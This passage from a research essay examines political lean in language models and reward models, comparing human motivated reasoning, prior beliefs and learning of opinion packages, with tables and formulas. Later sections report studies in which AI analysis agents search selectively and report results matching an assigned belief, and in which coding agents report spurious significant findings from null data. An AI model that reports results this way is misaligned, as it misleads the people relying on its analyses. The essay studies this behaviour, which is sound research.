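This study found only a slight rightward tilt in base models, though later papers sometimes cite it as showing that they lean right. All the base models matched moderates best, and davinci matched conservatives and liberals almost equally. Feedback training then moved OpenAI's models toward liberals relative to conservatives, while AI21's models changed much less.

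Although text-davinci-003 moved left relative to davinci, it matched every group less well, including liberals, for whom its score fell least. It usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, whereas liberals disagree among themselves. On some topics, such as religion, its answers were closer to those of conservatives.

*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) found that base models' answers looked neutral, but couldn't determine which stage of training causes the lean. Ceron and colleagues later studied OLMo 3, an open model with public data from several training stages, and found that its base version already took the same side as the later versions on every policy issue, usually less strongly. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 1.7 to 1 in the model's original training text, and by 4.5 to 1 and 6.3 to 1 in two later datasets. Later training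 therefore probably strengthens a lean the base model already has, although these are correlations from one model family.

### The people who supply the comparisons

Human judges could be one source of that strengthening. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's tuned models best matched the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people, and that the contractors in OpenAI's 2022 study were mostly young and college-educated. They cautioned that OpenAI hasn't published who judged the answers for its commercial models.

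The contractors' choices may also reflect OpenAI's own views. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the company screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, and agreement below 75% counted against them. It also graded their sample answers to sensitive prompts.

Judges' politics can affect a trained model, but perhaps only in limited ways. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts. Conservatives rated the answers as more sensitive and emotionally aware than liberals did, but politics made no significant difference to ratings of toxicity, stereotyping or helpfulness. Liberals and conservatives may therefore agree more about some kinds of harm than the abortion example suggests.

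The researchers then trained models on each group's ratings of emotional awareness. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. For comparison, training on everyone's ratings raised the score by 0.083. The choice of group had no significant effect on toxicity, and the study didn't test opinions on policy.

Harm ratings can also depend on which judges a developer keeps. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that dropping the least consistent judges reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

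Left-leaning judges don't fully explain the lean. The seven reward models that Elle tested best matched the opinions of Southerners and people with less formal education, not those of the young graduates whom OpenAI hired. The truth-trained models also leaned left, without learning from anyone's preferences.

### What each explanation predicts about size

A cause that stays the same across model sizes makes the lean grow with size only if larger models learn their training target better. For example, judges with the same politics would push a small and a large reward model in the same direction, but the large one would lean further only if it predicted the judges' choices more accurately.

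Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, provide data that allow a rough comparison. They trained reward models with 7 and 72 billion parameters from the same Qwen2.5 family on three preference datasets. These are the percentages of pairs in which each model scored the better answer higher, after an adjustment for length and formatting:

| What makes an answer better | HelpSteer2, 7B → 72B | UltraFeedback, 7B → 72B | RLHFlow, 7B → 72B |
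|---|---|---|---|
| It is correct (knowledge questions) | 63.6 → 70.2 | 65.6 → 72.4 | 68.0 → 79.0 |
| People preferred it | 63.3 → 64.8 | 63.2 → 65.1 | 66.2 → 68.1 |
| It is less harmful (RMB test) | 72.7 → 69.4 | 69.7 → 69.6 | 62.9 → 60.5 |
| It is safer (RewardBench test) | 90.7 → 92.0 | 91.8 → 93.5 | 90.9 → 92.1 |

Suppose a lean grows in proportion to how far these percentages exceed the 50% expected from guessing. A lean caused by accuracy would then be 43–62% larger in the bigger model, while one caused by people's preferences would be 11–14% larger. A lean caused by harmlessness could grow or shrink, depending on the test.

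Human choices are noisy, so a small gain in predicting them may hide a larger gain in learning what people generally like. The size of the gain also varies between datasets. For judgments of helpfulness, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives this approximate formula:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\log\frac{D}{8\times10^{4}}$$

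where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. A tenfold increase in size adds 0.7 percentage points if the logarithm is base 10, or 1.6 if it is natural. In OpenAI's summarization study, by contrast, each doubling added about 1.8 points, which would come to about 6 points for a tenfold increase. Judges' preferences could therefore produce a noticeable trend on some datasets and almost none on others.

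The gap should widen most clearly with model size if it comes from accuracy, but only on pairs where the facts favour one side. On topics where they don't, such as abortion or family leave, a larger model's better knowledge should make no difference. If the gap also widens with size on those topics, something other than accuracy must be widening it.

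## Do the human findings explain the trend in reward models?

The human findings explain only part of the trend. Motivated numeracy, the best known of them, explains almost none of it, because a reward model has no group to defend. But a reward model starts from a base model that has learned which political opinions go together, and well-informed people seem to learn this too. This similarity could explain why larger models have stronger political patterns. It can't explain on its own why the scores move left, which would require another cause, such as an imbalance in the training text.

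### The argument from people to models

Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. People with more skill or knowledge show stronger ideological patterns.
2. A particular mechanism causes this.
3. The same mechanism, or a close counterpart, operates in reward models and gets stronger with size.
4. In a reward model, it would produce what Fulay and colleagues observed, a left lean that usually grows with size.

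The opening claim holds much better for knowledge than for skill. Politically informed people disagree more on issues that divide their leaders, but in the large representative test of numeracy, being more numerate did not increase bias. Stagnaro and colleagues also checked liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans separately and found no increase in either group.

Larger models tend to have both more knowledge and more skill, but a typical reward model has little chance to use skill selectively because it processes a statement once and outputs a score. Kahan and colleagues' explanation of their 2017 result requires two steps, in which people form a first impression and then look again if that impression is unwelcome. Well-informed people are therefore a better comparison for large reward models than people who are good at arithmetic.

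Researchers still disagree about the mechanism in people. People may be defending an identity, relying on what they already believe, or drawing on better knowledge of which opinions their side holds. These explanations would work quite differently in a reward model.

### Defending an identity

As Glüer-Pagin and Spectre reconstruct Kahan's account, identity defence requires a belief that marks membership in a group, such as doubt about COVID-19 vaccines, and a person who would lose something by giving that belief up. A reward model belongs to no group and loses nothing by scoring a statement one way or the other. Training does penalize it for disagreeing with a label, but it does so whichever party the label favours. If Democrats supplied all the labels, the model would learn to score statements as Democrats do, but it would have no standing among Democrats to protect. The truth-trained Pythia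 models lacked even that influence, because they weren't trained on anyone's preferences.

Language models can still behave as if they had an identity when a prompt assigns one. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (2025), Dash and colleagues gave models political personas (instructions to answer as a certain kind of person) and had them interpret gun-control data, as in the 2017 experiment. The models were more often right when the correct answer suited the persona. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split in six models. Without a persona, they generally didn't endorse messages that used persuasion techniques, but their ratings diverged when they were given partisan personas.

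Models without a persona don't seem to reproduce human motivated reasoning. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four political experiments on ten models. In one of the original studies, people who expected to have to justify their party affiliation agreed more with their party. The researchers gave the models the same materials and used a rank correlation to compare the models' average answers across conditions with people's. No correlation was strong, and the highest was 0.53. Only three models answered often enough to be compared on all four experiments.

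This failure is unsurprising, since a model without a party has no affiliation to justify. But a smaller test with demographic personas didn't produce a human-like pattern either. Reasoning ability didn't clearly help. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before answering, had an average correlation of 0.17 with people's answers, compared with 0.24 for GPT-4o mini, which doesn't reason first.

In tests by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, models' answers moved toward whichever side's assumptions the question contained, by an average of 1.14 points on a five-point scale, whereas a model defending an identity should also resist the other side's arguments. Some of that movement may just be agreement with the assumption.

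### When personas read balanced information

In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) tested whether LLM personas change their minds as people do. They used data from America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 American voters received balanced briefings and discussed policy. They built a persona for each voter from 13 traits, including party, age and income, and asked models the same questions before and after giving them a briefing.

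Five of the questions, answered on a scale from 0 to 10, were about people on the other political side. The human participants became 0.21 points less hostile, while GPT-5.1's personas became 0.50 points more hostile. The personas of three other models became less hostile by 1.04 to 1.42 points, several times the human change, and DeepSeek V3's barely changed.

GPT-5.1's breakdown by party doesn't fit identity defence, although its overall result resembles it. Hostility rose by 0.37 points among its Democratic personas and 0.41 among its Republican ones, but by 0.69 among independents, who have the weakest party identity to defend. It is also unclear whom an independent would regard as the other side.

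A control condition also makes the results harder to interpret. When the researchers replaced the briefings with articles on topics such as pasta and chess, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each became 0.75 points less hostile. So more than half of Gemini's 1.36-point drop might have happened without any political information. Wali and Tayyab conclude that the models follow a stereotype of the persona instead of reasoning from the briefing. That seems plausible, but the comparison with people is loose because the voters also talked to one another, while the models in the main test only read.

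### Do larger models defend a persona more?

In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) found behaviour that looks much more like partisan defence, but only in their larger text models. They had each model take the Political Compass quiz as 200,000 personas, then selected 400 with extreme results. Each model then judged, as each of these personas, whether posts were hateful. One set consisted of 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups, and human labellers had classed every post in it as hateful.

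The table shows the percentage of posts that two Llama 3.1 models flagged as hateful:

| Target of the post | 8 billion: left personas | 8 billion: right personas | 70 billion: left personas | 70 billion: right personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66.4 | 47.9 | 69.6 | 51.0 |
| Democrats | 54.8 | 41.5 | 64.9 | 49.0 |
| Republicans | 51.2 | 40.6 | 55.5 | 68.0 |
| Right-wingers | 56.6 | 42.5 | 63.1 | 75.9 |

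In the smaller model, left-wing personas flagged more posts than right-wing personas did, whichever side the posts attacked. In the larger model, each side was more likely to flag attacks on itself. On a separate set of 10,000 statements, personas from the same quadrant of the compass agreed with one another more than with personas from other quadrants, and the effect size of this difference rose from 0.16 in the smaller model to 0.63 in the larger one.

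This is probably the closest thing to motivated numeracy that anyone has found in language models, but the personas selected for the larger Llama may have been more extreme to begin with. Civelli and colleagues selected the extreme personas separately for each model, using that model's own quiz answers, and the larger Llama's personas cover more of the compass.

Even if the effect is real, the larger model had no more at stake than the smaller one. A simpler explanation is that it better predicted how a partisan would react. Defensive behaviour in a model is therefore weak evidence of anything like a defensive motive. Fulay and colleagues' reward models also had no persona to imitate when they scored the TwinViews statements.

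### Relying on prior beliefs

A reward model does have a counterpart to prior belief, namely whatever its base model learned before reward training began. A simple average shows how this starting point could combine with new data. Suppose the base model's associations would give a lean of m and count for as much as k comparisons, and that the reward model then learns from n politically relevant comparisons with a lean of x. The final lean is

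$$\text{lean} = \frac{k\,m + n\,x}{k + n}$$

If m = 0.4, the data are balanced (x = 0) and n = 80,000, the final lean is 0.08 when k is 20,000 and 0.20 when k is 80,000. Real training isn't a simple average, but the example shows that a lean can grow because the starting point is harder to override, even if the starting point is no further left.

Christian and colleagues trained only small reward models, so it is unclear whether larger ones are harder to override. Larger models might need fewer examples to learn something new. If so, k would fall as model size increases, and the lean would shrink.

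For the truth-trained Pythia models, n is close to zero because their training data contained almost no politics. The formula then gives a lean of m for any value of k. If reliance on priors explains their trend, the larger base models must have started with stronger associations between truth and left-wing positions.

### What a prior belief does when a model can search

AI agents that analyse data can act on a belief in ways that a reward model can't. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 a paragraph stating a belief, such as that immigration weakens or strengthens support for the welfare state. They asked every agent to analyse the same survey data rigorously. Each agent tried ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report.

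The agents tended to report what their personas believed. The average gap between pro-immigration and anti-immigration agents was 0.020, 72% of the 0.028 gap among 42 teams of human researchers who had analysed the same data. When the data were scrambled so that immigration had no real connection to welfare attitudes, a gap of 0.008 remained.

In the logs, two agents found nearly the same negative relationship between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence for its view, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. Kahan and colleagues proposed that people check evidence selectively in a very similar way.

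However, opposing agents had almost the same results after the first round. The gap between their results grew as they kept searching, and again when they chose what to report. An ordinary reward model scores a statement in a single pass, with no comparable later rounds. The agents' results therefore support a human-like mechanism in AI systems that can search and revise, but they are weak evidence for one in ordinary reward models.

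A stated belief may also have little effect unless the agent can try many analyses and has a reason to look for a particular result. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran nearly 5,000 analyses with four AI models. Describing a hypothesis as plausible or implausible only modestly changed how often agents supported it. When agents were also strongly encouraged to look for confirmation, their rate of support was 34 to 66 percentage points higher than that of agents told only that the hypothesis was implausible. Belief may have had a stronger effect in the immigration study partly because each agent had to try 100 statistical models.

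Agents can search selectively without taking a political side. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, asked four leading agents for a compelling finding in simulated data that contained no real effects. The agents reported statistically significant results 54% to 98% of the time, whereas a valid test chosen in advance would do so about 5% of the time. Neither study varied model size alone, so we can't tell from them whether a stronger model would search more selectively.

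### Learning which opinions go together

The closest human counterpart to what reward models may be doing is in Zaller's model, where informed people hear more political messages and are better at recognizing which side they come from. Larger models predict text better, so they probably also learn more about which political opinions go together. This mechanism doesn't require a motive, and it can operate in a single forward pass because the learning has already happened.

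*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* offers a useful test. Its researchers added the label "left-libertarian" or "right-authoritarian" to each of 200,000 personas and had models take the Political Compass quiz again. A model that knows both packages should move the two versions far apart. The published average shifts give these distances between them, on axes that run from −10 to +10:

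| Model | Economic distance | Social distance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 5.26 | 4.66 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 5.69 | 9.08 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | −1.24 | 1.76 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 7.32 | 9.23 |

The negative number means the smallest Qwen model's "left-libertarian" version was to the economic right of its "right-authoritarian" one. In the larger Qwen model, the two versions were far apart and in the correct order. In Llama, nearly all of the growth was on the social axis. The paper warns against treating this as a general law of scaling, since it covers few model families and larger models didn't have larger shifts on every measure.

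Models also seem to know packages mainly where people have written about them. According to *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models give ideologically consistent answers to opinion surveys but much less consistent ones on bills in Congress and Supreme Court cases. The paper codes each vote as +1 if it matches most Republicans and −1 if it matches most Democrats, then measures the variance. If a model sides with one party a share p of the time, the variance is

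$$1 - (2p - 1)^2$$

The median variance for models was 0.66 on bills and 0.99 on court cases, which corresponds to siding with the same party about 79% and 55% of the time. The paper describes both as essentially an even split, but only the court case figure is close to one. On a comparable measure, the median was 0.19 for legislators and 0.30 for justices, or about 95% and 92% of the time.

The paper's explanation is that the text of a bill or case rarely makes its political direction obvious. That fits Zaller's model well, because in that model people also need cues about who supports what. TwinViews statements are more like survey questions than bills, so a larger reward model could easily have learned which political side each one belongs to.

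A model may learn which political views usually go together without applying that pattern in its answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes conversations in which users revealed their views on abortion and then asked about gun control. Only Grok's answers followed the usual pattern. On a scale from 0 (free access to guns) to 10 (strict control), its answers averaged 3.08 for strongly pro-life users and between 4.5 and 5.3 for everyone else. GPT's answers hardly varied, and Gemma refused every question about guns. Their training may have taught these assistants not to infer a user's view on one issue from their view on another, so a reward model could behave differently.

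### One lean or two sides?

The main mismatch between the two literatures is that studies of people usually compare two groups and find them further apart at higher levels of knowledge, while Fulay and colleagues' larger reward models mostly shifted in the same political direction.

Zaller's model can produce a one-way shift too, when leaders of both parties agree. A language model starts training with no party loyalty that would lead it to reject one side's messages, so a lopsided mix of messages could have a similar effect even if the sources disagree.

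With the percentages of left-leaning and right-leaning documents that Ceron and colleagues found in Pythia's training text, the left's margin among political documents is

$$\frac{4.46 - 1.75}{4.46 + 1.75} \approx 0.44$$

Suppose a small model absorbs a fifth of the political content in its training text and a large one absorbs four fifths, and each absorbs both sides equally well. If lean equals the margin multiplied by the share absorbed, it is about 0.09 in the small model and 0.35 in the large one. With balanced text, lean would be zero in both, although the large model would still have learned more about which opinions go together. With text that leaned right, the large model would lean further right than the small one.

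This calculation assumes that a model favours whatever it has read most often, which is doubtful. To predict text well, a model has to learn both sides' opinions and when each is likely to appear. For a left lean to appear, reward training must then connect high scores with something more common in left-leaning text, such as an association with truth or a certain style. The idea that models learn opinions in packages also can't easily explain why the truth-trained models leaned right on some topics, such as the death penalty.

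The widening gap between Llama and Gemma models over "freedom" and "love" is closer to what human studies call polarization than the TwinViews results are, because those results show a shared lean. However, the gap isn't between left and right. The persona experiments are also closer to human polarization, since they produce two diverging groups, but only because researchers assigned the sides.

### How the mechanisms differ in their predictions

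The mechanisms are easier to tell apart under conditions that Fulay and colleagues did not test. A neutral task here is one with no political content, such as reading the skin cream table.

| Mechanism | Only size increases | Training text leans right | Neutral tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity defence | No lean without an assigned side; opposing personas move further apart | No change unless the assigned side changes | No bias; larger models are more accurate |
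| Reliance on prior beliefs | Lean grows if the base model's associations become stronger or harder to override, and shrinks if they become easier to override | Lean moves right, most of all when there is little preference data | Bias toward whatever the base model already expects, such as that a skin cream works |
| Learning packages of opinion | Positions on different issues line up more closely; any lean follows the imbalance in the text and levels off once the model knows the packages | Larger models lean further right | No bias, except on subjects that the text links to a political side, such as country music |
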